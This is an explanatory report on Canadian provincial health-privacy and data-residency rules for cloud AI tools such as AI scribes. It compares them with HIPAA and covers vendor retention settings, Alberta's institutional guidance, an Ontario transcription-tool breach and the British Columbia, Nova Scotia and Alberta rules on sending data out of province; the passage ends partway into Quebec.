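# Data residency and privacy rules for cloud AI in Canadian health care, compared with HIPAA

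## What happens to patient information sent to a cloud language model

A cloud-hosted language model is a text-generating AI model that runs on a vendor's servers. The user's software sends it text or audio over the internet and receives the model's reply. A familiar example in health care is the AI scribe, a tool that records the conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts the visit note. *PIPA and AI scribes*, guidance for private clinics from British Columbia's privacy commissioner (OIPC BC), describes scribes that also fill in the electronic record, write referral letters or suggest diagnoses.

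Using a cloud language model on patient information gives that information to an outside company, so privacy law applies. In Canada, most of this law is provincial. A hospital or clinic must follow its province's statute, its own institution's approval rules and, in some places, limits on where patient information may go. American hospitals must follow HIPAA (the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act), a federal law, and any stricter state law. People often call the Canadian rules stricter, usually because they believe patient data must stay in Canada. Testing that claim requires knowing where a request to a language model goes and what data remains there after the reply.

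### One request, step by step

*Privacy Impact Assessment* (Moloo, 2025) describes how Scribeberry, a Canadian AI scribe, handles patient information. Moloo, a physician who co-founded the company, addressed the document to Alberta's privacy commissioner. A clinician's tablet, computer or phone picks up the conversation. A transcription server that Scribeberry controls turns the speech into text, and the company keeps no audio. The transcript then goes to OpenAI, whose model arranges it into a clinical note. Scribeberry stores the note in the clinician's account, in an encrypted database in Microsoft and Google data centres in Canada, until the clinician copies it into the patient's chart and deletes it. Backups hold further copies until a rolling purge clears them.

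OIPC BC points out that a recording captures things a doctor's notes would leave out, including asides and the patient's voice, from which software can infer age, ethnicity or emotional state. Recording can also start by accident. The regulator's guidance cites a privacy breach at an Ontario hospital, where a transcription tool came on during clinical rounds while staff were discussing patients.

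The transcript reaches the model's vendor through an API, which lets other software send requests to the vendor's computers. Encryption protects the text on the way, but a server has to decrypt it on arrival, and that server may belong to another company. For its American and European API addresses, OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare and keeps decryption within the region. As of November 2026, its developer documentation does not give that assurance for any other region.

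The next step is inference, in which the model reads the input and produces the output. Inference runs on specialised processors called GPUs, and in ordinary services the text is readable during this step. Encrypting the conversation in transit and in storage therefore does not hide it from the machine that summarises it. The model itself does not retain the exchange. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, describes them as stateless, meaning that they store neither prompts nor replies. However, OpenAI may cache the intermediate results of reading a prompt, in encrypted form, on the GPU machine for up to 24 hours.

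After the reply is sent, copies can remain in two further places. The first is what OpenAI calls application state, the content a feature saves in order to work. What is saved, and for how long, depends on which part of the API the software developer chose. The audio transcription service saves no application state, the Responses API keeps content for 30 days by default, and stored conversations remain until someone deletes them. The second is the abuse-monitoring log, which the vendor uses to detect misuse. By default, the log may hold prompts and replies for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it.

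OpenAI customers can apply for Zero Data Retention, which keeps their content out of the logs and stops eligible services from saving it. However, OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps any image its classifier flags so that a person can review it, regardless of the customer's retention settings. This could affect clinics that send photographs of children's skin conditions. OpenAI may also withdraw Zero Data Retention from a particular customer for particular models, on written notice.

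Vendor employees may read some of the data the vendor stores. When Microsoft's monitoring detects signs of misuse, software can review a sample of prompts and replies, followed by Microsoft employees if necessary. These employees need a manager's approval and work from secured computers. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, Microsoft commits to using reviewers located there. It makes no such commitment for Canada, so someone outside the country may read a log stored in Canada. Some customers can get approval to turn off both the storage and the human review.

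Finally, patient information may end up in a training set, the text developers use to build later models. Microsoft, and OpenAI for its API, say they do not train on customers' content without permission. Those promises cover the two companies' own conduct, but clinics often deal with them through a scribe vendor. OIPC BC warns that a scribe vendor may use what it collects for quality assurance, new products, model training, marketing or sale to third parties. Staff can also start using unapproved tools, and the legal scholar Teresa Scassa notes in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that recordings from such tools may end up training AI systems.

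### Storage, processing and legal reach

People tend to confuse data residency, processing location and data sovereignty when discussing where patient data is. Data residency is a requirement or promise to store data, and sometimes also to process it, in a given province or country. Processing location is where inference runs. Data sovereignty concerns whose laws and courts have authority over the data. A vendor that does well on one of these may do poorly on another.

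OpenAI's documentation treats storage and processing separately. An organisation that uses the API can choose Canada as the region for its project, but OpenAI offers storage there and not processing. The same is true of Australia, Japan, India, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Only the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates have both. Where a region lacks processing, OpenAI may process the content outside it and may store it there temporarily. *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* likewise lists Canada for storage but not for inference. If a Calgary clinic selects Canada, its saved conversations are therefore stored in Canada, but the text of each new request may be processed in another country.

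OpenAI requires API customers to get approval for a control that keeps content out of its abuse logs, such as Zero Data Retention, before they can choose Canada or any other region outside the United States. A customer with Zero Data Retention who uses eligible services leaves almost nothing in storage, so the residency promise covers very little. Inference still processes patient information, and OpenAI does not promise to run it in Canada.

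The promise also leaves out what OpenAI calls system data, which covers account details, usage statistics, billing records, support requests and the templates that specify the fields in the model's answer. OpenAI defines this category as free of customer content, so a hospital has to make sure its staff do not paste a patient's history into a support ticket.

Even with regional inference, some processing may happen outside the region. ChatGPT's guarantee covers the GPU work on customer content. Request routing and text extraction from uploaded PDF or Word files may happen elsewhere, so a clinic's entire referral letter could be processed outside the region. Anything the model sends to an outside service, such as a web search provider, falls under that provider's own terms.

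Other vendors handle storage and processing differently, and where the data goes depends on the settings the customer chooses. Microsoft's standard deployments keep prompts and replies within the geography that the customer picked. Its "Global" deployments store data in that geography but may process it wherever Microsoft runs the model, and batch jobs always work this way. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a similar choice between routing requests within one geography and routing them worldwide. According to its *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026), the worldwide option costs less per token for OpenAI's models. OpenAI adds 10 per cent to the price of its newer models when a customer uses a regional address. In both cases the setting with no limit on location is cheaper, and a developer who has had no instructions about patient data may well choose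 it.

Moloo's assessment states that the design keeps Canadian health information "within Canadian jurisdiction", with servers in Toronto, Montreal and Edmonton. For the language model step, however, it names only OpenAI's "secure endpoint" and gives no location. OpenAI's regional offers have changed since the assessment was written in May 2025, so OpenAI's current documentation cannot establish where those requests ran. A clinic would need the answer in writing. Servers in Canadian cities also don't guarantee that only Canadian jurisdiction applies, because the data centres belong to Microsoft and Google, and a company can face court orders from its home country as well as from the country where its servers are located.

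A clinic that sends information abroad must also still follow its own province's law. OIPC BC states that British Columbia's private-sector statute continues to apply to personal information that leaves the province, and that an organisation remains responsible for information under its control even when another company holds it.

### Who makes the rules

The Constitution Act, 1867 gives the provinces authority over hospitals and over property and civil rights, and they write most of the law on health privacy. Which statute applies depends on the province and on who holds the information.

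| Holder | Alberta | Ontario | British Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, physicians and other health providers | Health Information Act (HIA) | Personal Health Information Protection Act (PHIPA) | Public-sector act for most hospitals; private-sector act for most clinics |
| Public bodies | Protection of Privacy Act | Separate provincial and municipal acts | Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act |
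| Private firms | Personal Information Protection Act | Federal law (PIPEDA) | Personal Information Protection Act |

Alberta and British Columbia have separate statutes that are both called the Personal Information Protection Act. One organisation can also fall under two laws. Alberta Health Services, the province's public health authority, is subject to the Health Information Act (HIA) for health information and, as a public body, to the Protection of Privacy Act. The Protection of Privacy Act took effect in June 2025, as Mondaq reported, and replaced the privacy rules in an older statute that many Alberta documents still name.

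The federal Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) governs private organisations in their commercial activities. The federal Privacy Act applies to care that the federal government runs itself, for instance in federal prisons and the armed forces. In Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec, PIPEDA generally gives way to the province's own law, but only while the information stays inside the province, as Alberta Health Services explains to companies that want to work with it. PIPEDA may therefore apply if a private firm sends a transcript across a border for inference.

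Ontario and Alberta place the main duties on the custodian, who is legally responsible for health information and may be a hospital, a health authority or a physician. *Ontario AI scribe guidance signals emerging regulatory baseline* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes an Ontario custodian as a person or organisation that PHIPA identifies and that has custody or control of the information. A vendor that handles the information for a custodian has a different status. Alberta calls it an information manager and requires an agreement between the two. The College of Physicians and Surgeons of Alberta (CPSA), which regulates the province's doctors, considers that an AI scribe company is likely an information manager and that using one does not reduce the custodian's accountability.

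Vendors do not always describe themselves as information managers. Moloo's assessment lists Scribeberry as the custodian, the clinicians who use the product as its affiliates, and the cloud companies as information managers. Under the College's interpretation, the doctor would be the custodian and Scribeberry the information manager. This difference determines who has to answer for a mistake.

Independent privacy commissioners oversee these laws. Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner, for example, is an officer of the legislature who reports to it rather than to the government, and oversees PHIPA as well as the provincial and municipal public-sector acts. Alberta and British Columbia have their own commissioners, and a federal commissioner oversees PIPEDA and the Privacy Act.

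HIPAA sets a national minimum for the privacy of patient information in the United States, and states may add stricter rules. Its protection depends on who holds the data. *High-reward, high-risk technologies* (Corfmat, Martineau and Régis, 2025) describes its Privacy Rule as covering certain entities within the traditional health system. HIPAA protects a heart-rate reading in a hospital chart, but usually not the same reading in a consumer watch app. The law also applies to a hospital's vendors, mainly through a contract that the hospital must sign with each of them.

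All these laws depend on whether information is identifiable, meaning that someone could work out whom it is about. In Alberta, health information includes registration details such as demographics and billing as well as diagnosis and treatment. Information is de-identified by removing names, numbers and other details that point to the person. Vendors often want to keep and reuse de-identified data, and OIPC BC tells clinics to find out exactly what a vendor means by "de-identified". Voice recordings are hard to de-identify because the voice itself can identify the speaker even after every name is removed. A transcript without the patient's name could also identify them if it mentions a rare diagnosis, an employer and a small town. Corfmat and colleagues note that AI development looks for correlations across data sets, which can re-identify people in data that was originally anonymous, and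 that more thorough anonymisation tends to make the data less useful.

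## Alberta's 2023 instruction on unapproved AI programs

Privacy statutes leave employers to decide, within the law, whether a nurse may use a particular chatbot at work. Most hospital staff in Alberta first got an answer on 25 August 2023, when Mauro Chies, then chief executive of Alberta Health Services (AHS), sent a regular newsletter to all staff, physicians and volunteers. *AHS Update* (Chies, 2023) included a short item headed "Preliminary guidelines for use of artificial intelligence at AHS", placed after news on other topics.

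### What Alberta Health Services told staff

The item contained instructions for staff to keep confidential health, personal and business information out of any AI program that AHS had not approved, and to "use caution when accessing AI websites with AHS devices". Chies explained that sharing such information with generative AI sites such as ChatGPT put the organisation at risk "because we can't control what these sites do with the information". Staff who opened an AI site on an AHS device might see a reminder about appropriate use. Chies presented this as interim guidance while AHS considered its approach to third-party AI programs.

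The instruction was institutional policy. Chies cited no statute, and the ban covered business information, which health privacy law does not protect. It applied to programs that had not been approved, and the item did not mention where a program stores or processes data. Read literally, the instruction barred staff from using an unapproved chatbot for confidential work even if its servers were in Edmonton. Using an approved one running in Virginia would have complied with the guidelines, although the HIA might still have imposed conditions. Staff could still use ChatGPT for work that involved nothing confidential.

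Physicians who read the item would have learned little except that ChatGPT was unapproved. Chies did not name any approved program or explain how a program could be approved.

Later writers have made the guidelines sound firmer and more concerned with borders than they were. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which tested models small enough to run on a hospital's own hardware, calls the guidelines a "directive" and presents them as a response to the worry that cloud tools may send sensitive information to servers outside the country. It mentions them just after stating that Canadian privacy rules are stricter than HIPAA, so a reader could easily conclude that Alberta had banned foreign processing. One of the paper's authors works at a Calgary hospital, and the worry about foreign servers may well have been common inside AHS,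 but it does not appear in what Chies sent. A hospital can lose control of its data to any outside company that has made no commitments to it, including a Canadian one.

### The provincial government's directive

Part of the confusion may come from an actual directive. On 13 October 2023, seven weeks after Chies's newsletter, the provincial government approved its *Acceptable Use of Third-Party Natural Language Generators Directive* (2023). "Natural language generators" was the government's term for programs like ChatGPT. The directive binds the staff of government departments, including contractors, volunteers and students, and the staff of agencies, boards and commissions listed in a provincial regulation. The government encourages bodies not on the list to follow it too.

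The directive is stricter than the AHS guidelines. Government staff may enter only content that is already public, so they may not enter an unpublished memo even if it isn't confidential. A separate clause forbids entering personal information that the government holds. Staff must check the accuracy of the program's output and label any of its text they use word for word. Breaking the rules can lead to discipline under the Public Service Act.

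A department that wants to build a chatbot into its regular work can complete a security threat and risk assessment with the government's cybersecurity staff, and the result may permit uses that the directive otherwise prohibits. The Government of Alberta's *Use of Third-Party Natural Language Generators Guideline* (2023), issued the same day as the directive, says such an assessment can clear even material classified as "Protected". Under the guideline, summarising a public scientific paper needs no permission, and proofreading an internal document may be possible after an assessment. Prohibited uses include drafting briefing materials for a minister and transcribing internal government meetings with services such as Otter.ai.

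The HIA takes precedence over the directive for patient information, and the government describes the Act and its related policies as "paramount". A physician therefore has to check the Act and the hospital's own rules to find out whether a patient's chart may be entered into a chatbot. Like the AHS guidelines, the directive does not specify where data must be stored.

The directive still appears to be in force, although a broader policy now overlaps with it. The Government of Alberta's *Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy* (2025), which took effect on 1 May 2025, lets staff use any system on the Technology and Innovation ministry's approved list. Staff may also try systems the ministry has not reviewed, unless it has blocked them, but only with public content. The policy has no clause repealing the 2023 directive, and the government lists both on its policy site. The site gives the directive's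 status as "Approved", with a review date of 13 October 2025 that has now passed. Meanwhile, the OECD's *AI-Enabled Government Services Modernisation (Alberta)* (2026) describes the government as deploying generative AI to its own staff.

### Advice to doctors and small clinics

Neither document was written for family doctors in private practice, whose guidance came from their regulator and the privacy commissioner. The College of Physicians and Surgeons of Alberta (CPSA) published its first advice on AI-generated patient records on 1 September 2023, according to its *From Matrix to medicine*. Two weeks later, in *Should I use AI to complete my charts?* (2023), the college answered members who had asked whether to use new AI note-writing tools. It did not forbid the tools, but it told doctors to get the patient's consent, protect privacy, check notes for accuracy and check any suggested diagnosis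 for bias. Doctors remained responsible for the record whether or not they used AI, and the college advised "great caution" until more was known.

Alberta's Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner (OIPC), which is separate from the British Columbia office of the same name, followed in November with *Guidance for Small Custodians on the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The guidance states that Alberta has no law specific to AI but that the HIA applies whenever an AI system processes health information. A custodian therefore needs legal authority for each purpose the information will serve.

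In practice, this means finding out what the vendor does with the data. A clinic may have authority to use a recorded visit to write the patient's note but not to let the vendor reuse it for training or sales. If so, OIPC expects the clinic to have the vendor change the service or to limit the secondary use. This gives Chies's worry a legal basis. A doctor who pastes a chart into a consumer chatbot has usually negotiated nothing with the company and can do little to limit how it uses the text.

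OIPC also told custodians to submit a privacy impact assessment (PIA) before starting, as the HIA requires. It supplied a long list of questions for clinics to ask vendors, including whether information leaves Alberta or Canada, who manages the encryption keys, whether the data will be used to train the system, and which standard the vendor uses when it claims to anonymise data. OIPC warned that if ransomware disables an AI note-taker that a clinic depends on, appointments could take nearly twice as long.

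CPSA's current advice, *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice* (2025, revised March 2026), goes further than its 2023 version and covers any AI tool used in care, including diagnostic ones. The college advises doctors to keep names, addresses, personal health numbers and other direct identifiers out of a tool unless it meets the legal requirements for privacy and security. It concedes that this creates a "conundrum", because these tools often need personal clinical details to be useful.

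The college states that its advice does not define a standard of practice, but some of it is required by law. A doctor who is a custodian and adopts a commercial AI tool must file a PIA under the HIA.

### Who approves a tool today

Alberta has since divided the work of AHS among several agencies. AHS still exists, but Health Shared Services, formerly part of AHS, now sets the rule and provides privacy services to the other agencies under transitional agreements. Its *Privacy Management Program* (2026), revised in June, applies to nine organisations, including AHS, Acute Care Alberta, Cancer Care Alberta, Primary Care Alberta and Recovery Alberta.

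The current rule is a stricter version of the 2023 guidelines. Any AI that Health Shared Services has not assessed for privacy and security risks is unapproved, and staff may enter only public information into it. The agencies classify information as restricted, confidential, protected or public, and all health information is at least confidential. The 2023 guidelines mentioned only confidential information, but the current rule also keeps the lower "protected" class out of unapproved tools. It makes no exception for models that run on a hospital's own computers, so the small local models that Wang and colleagues tested would also need an assessment.

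The answer to "may I use this?" now depends on the workplace.

| Workplace | Who decides on a tool | What may go into a tool nobody has approved |
|---|---|---|
| Provincial health agency, including its hospitals | Health Shared Services | Public information |
| Government department | Ministry of Technology and Innovation | Public content, unless the ministry has blocked the tool |
| Private clinic | The custodian, who must file a PIA with the commissioner | No direct patient identifiers, on the college's advice |

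In *Alberta's approach to clinical AI* (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026), the chief medical information officer of Health Shared Services described how the agencies choose tools. Clinicians and staff first judge whether a proposed tool would help their work. Health Shared Services favours tools that serve many kinds of users and fit inside Connect Care, the province-wide clinical record system, which has more than 130,000 users. Health Shared Services then compares the costs of building and buying the tool.

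A team from digital health, clinical care, law, privacy and risk management has identified risks including fabricated output, bias, cyberattacks and data sovereignty. Where data goes is therefore one of many risks considered at this stage. Lower-risk tools can move through the process faster. New tools go to a small group of users first, and Health Shared Services widens access if the results are good. Users must complete training before they start, a requirement the chief medical information officer compares to getting a driver's licence.

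The people responsible for a new system must also complete its privacy impact assessment (PIA), and Health Shared Services submits every PIA involving health information to the commissioner. Vendors must submit their own privacy programs for assessment before they get access to the agencies' information.

So far this process has given staff one general chatbot. In July 2025, Alberta Health Services' *AHS Update* (2025) announced that all staff could use Microsoft's Copilot Chat, the only AI chatbot approved at AHS. *Microsoft Copilot Chat*, a page in Connect Care's clinician manual, extends that approval to the other health agencies. It notes that ChatGPT is not approved. The two are treated differently because the agencies have a business licence for Copilot. When staff sign in with their work account, a green shield icon shows that Microsoft's enterprise data protection is on, which keeps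 prompts out of model training. Clinicians who use a personal account don't get the approved version.

The agencies have given clinicians inconsistent answers on whether patient information may go into Copilot. Health Shared Services' June 2026 program permits "any classification of information" once staff sign in with their employer's credentials, which would include patient charts. The Connect Care manual, however, tells clinicians to contact the privacy team before using Copilot Chat with identifiable health information.

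Connect Care's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a more general page in the same manual, is more restrictive still. It allows patient data only in models that are built into Connect Care or approved for use with it, and that have a completed privacy assessment, such as Jenkins, the province's own AI scribe. It gives a reason similar to the one Chies gave in 2023, that an outside company may keep the data and use it to retrain a model. Until the agencies reconcile these texts, clinicians would be wise to ask the privacy team before using AI with patient data.

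### When staff use unapproved tools

The chief medical information officer reports increasingly frequent and intense calls from clinicians to "give us AI tools now!" and says that colleagues see AI as relief from burnout. Under these conditions, people turn to consumer chatbots because pasting a chart into a browser is much faster than waiting for a tool to be approved.

It is hard to know how many Canadian health workers use unapproved AI programs. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that publicly documented health-care cases with unapproved AI as the root cause remain rare, but also that these leaks happen silently, when someone copies patient data into a chatbot. The few known cases are therefore weak evidence that the practice is rare, because a hospital cannot report copying it never learns about.

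An Ontario hospital's privacy breach was discovered because AI scribe software emailed its transcript to the people it had recorded. British Columbia's commissioner cites this case in its guidance on scribes. The facts come from *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario to the hospital, which the letter does not name.

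On 23 September 2024, hospital physicians met online for hepatology rounds to discuss patients with liver disease. Otter.ai, a transcription tool the hospital had not approved, joined and recorded the meeting. The account belonged to a physician who had left the hospital in June 2023. While employed there, the physician had used a personal email address for the meeting group, against hospital policy, and the organiser never removed it from the invitation after the physician left. Scassa explains that closing the physician's hospital email account therefore made no difference. In September 2024, the physician installed Otter.ai on a personal device and gave it access to a personal calendar. The tool joined through the meeting link in that calendar.

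After the meeting, Otter.ai automatically sent participants a summary and gave them access to the transcript, and the hospital discovered the recording. The physicians had discussed seven inpatients, and the transcript included names, diagnoses and treatment. The hospital reported the breach to the commissioner on 17 December 2024, twelve weeks after the meeting. It wrote to the five surviving patients the same day.

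To contain the breach, the hospital asked all 65 people on the recipient list to delete the email, and 53 confirmed that they had done so or had never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The former physician confirmed removing hospital material from personal accounts and devices, but did not respond when the hospital asked them to send Otter.ai a deletion request. The hospital did not send one itself.

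The organization blocked AI scribe sites on its network and rewrote its policy and privacy training to cover AI tools, which the training the physician completed in 2021 and 2022 had not mentioned. Staff now learn that entering patient information into an unapproved tool is a breach that can bring personal fines of up to $200,000.

These measures probably would not have prevented the recording. A firewall stops people on site from opening Otter.ai, but this account holder was off site and the tool joined through a valid meeting link. A staff policy has little effect on someone who left 15 months earlier. *Provincial Regulator Weighs in on AI Transcription Tools After Hospital Privacy Breach* (2026), from the law firm Carters, uses the case to illustrate the risks of unapproved AI tools. That is fair, but an out-of-date invitation list contributed just as much to the breach.

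The commissioner's office made eight recommendations in its letter of 27 October 2025, several of which address that weakness. It asked the hospital to audit how it removes departing staff from its systems, including calendar invitations, and to use a virtual lobby for every online meeting about patients, so that the host has to admit each participant manually. It also asked the hospital to tell staff more clearly to use only hospital-approved devices for work, and to bring its AI governance into line with the commissioner's guidance, which calls for a governance committee, risk management and contractual safeguards.

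The commissioner's office held that the hospital, as custodian, should itself have asked Otter.ai to delete the recording to contain the breach. It recommended that the hospital do so now and that the privacy office contact the outside company directly in any similar breach. The hospital had until 27 January 2026 to report on its progress. None of the eight recommendations concerns the location of Otter.ai's servers.

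## Whether health information may leave the province or the country

No national rule in Canada requires patient information to stay in the country, and most provinces let it leave if the hospital or clinic meets certain conditions. The belief that it must stay probably owes much to British Columbia, which banned its public bodies from storing personal information abroad between 2004 and 2021, and to Nova Scotia, where a similar ban is still in force.

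The laws take three approaches. Some ban storage or access outside Canada, with exceptions. Others allow it on a condition, such as a written agreement or a risk assessment. The rest do not mention location, and the holder of the information has the same duty to protect it wherever it goes.

| Jurisdiction | Law and section | Applies to | What it requires | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Scotia | Personal Information International Disclosure Protection Act, s. 5 | Public bodies, including hospitals, and their service providers | Storage and access only in Canada, unless the patient consents, the Act allows the disclosure or the head of the body approves | Ban with exceptions, due for repeal on 1 April 2027 |
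| British Columbia, public | Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act, s. 33.1, with a 2021 regulation | Public bodies, including health authorities and most hospitals | An additional assessment before sensitive information goes into storage outside Canada | Condition |
| British Columbia, private | Personal Information Protection Act | Most private clinics | Reasonable protection wherever the information is | No location rule |
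| Alberta | Health Information Regulation, s. 8(4) | Custodians | A written agreement with five elements before a person outside Alberta stores, uses or receives the information | Condition |
| Quebec, health | Act respecting health and social services information (Law 5) | Health and social services bodies | An assessment before information leaves Quebec | Condition |
| Quebec, private | Private-sector privacy act, s. 17, as amended by Law 25 | Private firms | An assessment that finds adequate protection, and a written agreement | Condition |
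| Ontario | PHIPA, s. 50 | Custodians | One of several listed grounds for disclosing information to a person outside Ontario | Condition, though a vendor acting for the hospital may fall outside it |
| Federal | PIPEDA, Schedule 1, clause 4.1.3 | Private firms in commercial activity | Comparable protection, by contract or other means, while a vendor processes the information | No location rule |

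Alberta rewrote much of its health privacy law in June 2026. The requirement appears to have survived, but its section number may have changed.

### The bans in British Columbia and Nova Scotia

In 2004, British Columbia's government planned to hire the Canadian arm of Maximus, an American company, to administer the province's public health insurance plan. A public employees' union sued to stop the contract, arguing that the US government could use the USA PATRIOT Act, an anti-terrorism law, to obtain patients' records from the company. The contract went ahead, and the court dismissed the challenge in 2005, but by then the legislature had changed the law.

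In October 2004, British Columbia added section 30.1 to its Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act. The section required public bodies to ensure that personal information in their custody or control was "stored only in Canada and accessed only in Canada". It made exceptions for people who consented in a prescribed form and for disclosures that the Act allowed. Because the section covered access as well as storage, a hospital could not comply by keeping its database in Vancouver while a support team in Texas logged in.

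Section 30.1 applied to health authorities, most hospitals, universities and government ministries, but never to family doctors' private clinics. So even when the province's rules were strictest, private clinics and most hospitals followed different rules for cloud software.

The legislature and the government loosened the ban in stages. In 2019, the legislature permitted processing outside Canada as long as nobody deliberately looked at the information and only metadata remained stored there. Inference with no retention would have come close to meeting these conditions, but keeping abuse-monitoring logs, as vendors do by default, would have violated them. In March 2020, as the pandemic moved appointments online, a ministerial order temporarily let public bodies use communication tools hosted abroad.

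The legislature repealed section 30.1 in November 2021. Its replacement, section 33.1, allows a public body to disclose personal information outside Canada only in accordance with the minister's regulations. The main regulation, the Personal Information Disclosure for Storage Outside of Canada Regulation, requires an additional assessment when a public body plans to store sensitive personal information, such as patient records, abroad. The public body weighs the risks and its planned safeguards, then decides whether to go ahead. N49 Labs, in an overview of Canadian residency rules, describes the result as a case-by-case risk assessment in place of a blanket prohibition.

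The regulation concerns storage, so it is less clear what it requires of a health authority that sends transcripts to a model in Virginia under a contract that prohibits keeping a copy there. The additional assessment arguably does not apply, but the ordinary privacy impact assessment does, and a careful health authority would cover the foreign processing in it. The 2021 reform that removed British Columbia's data residency rule also required public bodies to report privacy breaches and run privacy management programs, and those requirements took effect in February 2023.

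Nova Scotia's Personal Information International Disclosure Protection Act, passed in 2006, copies the first version's wording on storage and access "only in Canada" almost exactly. It binds public bodies, including hospitals, and directly binds their service providers. A private physician's office is not a public body, so the Act covers it only when it works as a service provider to one.

The ban has a large exception. The head of a public body may allow storage or access outside Canada if they conclude that this meets the "necessary requirements" of the body's operation, and may set any conditions they think advisable. The head must report each decision, with reasons, to the Minister of Justice within 90 days of the end of the year. A Halifax hospital could therefore lawfully use a language model hosted in the United States if its chief executive approved this and reported the decision.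 The Act does not define how necessary the tool has to be, but the decision would be harder to justify if the hospital could buy a comparable tool hosted in Canada.

It is also unclear whether information has been "accessed" when a computer in another country processes a transcript that no person sees. The 2019 amendment resolved this question for British Columbia. Nova Scotia's Act has no matching provision, so the cautious reading is that running inference abroad needs the head's approval.

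The question may not matter for much longer because, according to N49 Labs, the province has announced a new Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act for 1 April 2027 and will repeal the 2006 Act at the same time. The ban applies until then, so a hospital that signs a three-year contract in December 2026 needs approval under the old law for the first few months and should expect to review the arrangement under the new one.

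### Alberta's written agreement

Alberta has no ban, but it regulates out-of-province vendors in some detail. Section 60 of the HIA requires custodians to take reasonable steps to protect health information, including information that someone will store or use outside Alberta. Section 8(4) of the Health Information Regulation adds a written agreement, which the custodian must sign with the outside person before the information is stored, used or disclosed there. The agreement must:

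1. let the custodian retain control over the health information;
2. adequately address the risks of storing, using or disclosing it outside the province;
3. require the other party to implement and maintain adequate safeguards;
4. allow the custodian to monitor compliance;
5. contain remedies for a breach of the agreement.

This rule applies to health information that leaves Alberta, even if it stays in Canada. A clinic in Calgary needs the same agreement for a data centre in Toronto as for one in Virginia. Scribeberry keeps its servers in three cities, and only Edmonton is in Alberta. An Alberta doctor therefore cannot tell whether the rule applies from a vendor's assurance that data "stays in Canada".

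The word "used" in Alberta's rule matters for language models because inference is a use of the transcript even when the vendor keeps no copy. Zero retention therefore does not remove the need for an agreement. In this respect, Alberta's wording fits cloud AI better than British Columbia's regulation, which concerns storage.

For an AI scribe, the first element would normally mean that the clinic can have its notes returned or deleted and that the vendor cannot use them for other purposes. The second calls for terms that address the risks of the particular arrangement. For example, a clause about locked server rooms in Montreal does not address the risk of sending transcripts to a model in the United States.

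Monitoring a cloud vendor is difficult for a small clinic. A doctor with two employees cannot inspect a Microsoft data centre, so monitoring usually means reading independent audit reports, checking access logs and requiring the vendor to report problems.

The agreement requirement is harder to apply to subcontractors. The clinic signs with the scribe company, which sends the text to OpenAI or another model vendor that the clinic has never dealt with. The regulation requires an agreement with the person who will store or use the information outside Alberta, which on a strict reading includes the model vendor. In practice, clinics rely on the scribe company to pass the same obligations down to its subcontractors. That is sensible, but it works only if the scribe company's contract with the model vendor contains those terms, so the clinic should ask to see them.

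Section 8(5) exempts disclosure for continuing treatment and care, so a Lethbridge doctor who refers a patient to a surgeon in Vancouver can send the chart without first negotiating a contract. A model vendor does not treat the patient, so the exemption does not cover transcription or note-writing. Alberta has also begun to let some users outside the province into its shared health record, Netcare. Alberta Netcare's *The Alberta EHR Regulation* explains that these users must meet eligibility criteria, receive only the permissions that suit their role and accept agreements with consequences for inappropriate access. Alberta thus allows information from its most comprehensive collection of patient records to cross the border under terms, much as section 8(4) does for other health information.

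#### What changed in 2026

The Health Statutes Amendment Act, 2025 (No. 2) (Bill 11) amended the HIA effective 22 June 2026, and further changes followed on 2 July. Osler's *Legislative Update Report No. 2026-12* (2026) also lists a new HIA regulation, the Health Information (Ministerial) Regulation, published in the provincial gazette on 15 June. Any hospital that cites section 8(4) from an older guide should check whether the section number is still correct.

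The evidence suggests that Alberta's earlier rules on storing health information outside the province still apply in substance. OIPC Alberta's *Health Information Act (HIA)*, dated October 2026, still lists the original Health Information Regulation alongside the new one. In *PIAs, shared custody, AI highlight changes to Alberta's Health Information Act*, privacy consultant Scott Sibbald names privacy impact assessments, shared health information, de-identification and AI as the main subjects of the amendments. He does not include storage outside the province, though his list is not complete.

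Physiotherapists became custodians under Alberta's Health Information Act (HIA) in 2026. The College of Physiotherapists of Alberta's *Privacy Guide for Alberta Physiotherapists* summarizes section 8(4) of the regulation for them. Under the guide, agreements with providers "located or storing information outside of Alberta" must protect the information and let the custodian monitor compliance. That phrase also covers Alberta companies with servers elsewhere and outside companies with servers in Alberta, two cases that the regulation's wording leaves a little vague.

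The college's *HIA Policies and Procedures for Alberta Physiotherapist Custodians Manual* (2026) lists what every agreement with an information manager must contain under section 7.2 of the regulation, wherever the vendor is. The list includes the custodian's control, the power to monitor, and remedies, which are three of the five elements that section 8(4) requires for out-of-province arrangements. Either the college merged two lists for its members' convenience, or the regulation's drafters extended those terms to all vendors. Either way, an agreement that contains all five elements should satisfy both sections, and the extra work for an out-of-province vendor is mostly describing and reducing the risks of the other location.

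The physiotherapists' move also changed the rules they must follow when using foreign vendors. Their private practices used to come under Alberta's private-sector act, which requires notice. According to Alberta Health Services' guidance for companies developing health technology, an organisation under that act must tell people, before or when it collects or transfers their information, how to find its policies on service providers outside Canada and who can answer questions about them. Under the HIA, the physiotherapist instead needs a contract with the vendor. The college requires patient notices to say whether an automated system, such as an AI scribe, will process the information, but does not require them to say where. Patients may therefore have better contractual protection than before but be less likely to learn that a transcript went abroad.

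### Quebec's assessment

Quebec also regulates transfers of information out of the province, and it requires more than Alberta does before a transfer. The rule comes from Law 25, a 2021 overhaul of Quebec's privacy statutes that was debated as Bill 64. According to DataGuidance, a legal reference service, the bill introduced an assessment of "privacy-related factors" before cross-border transfers.

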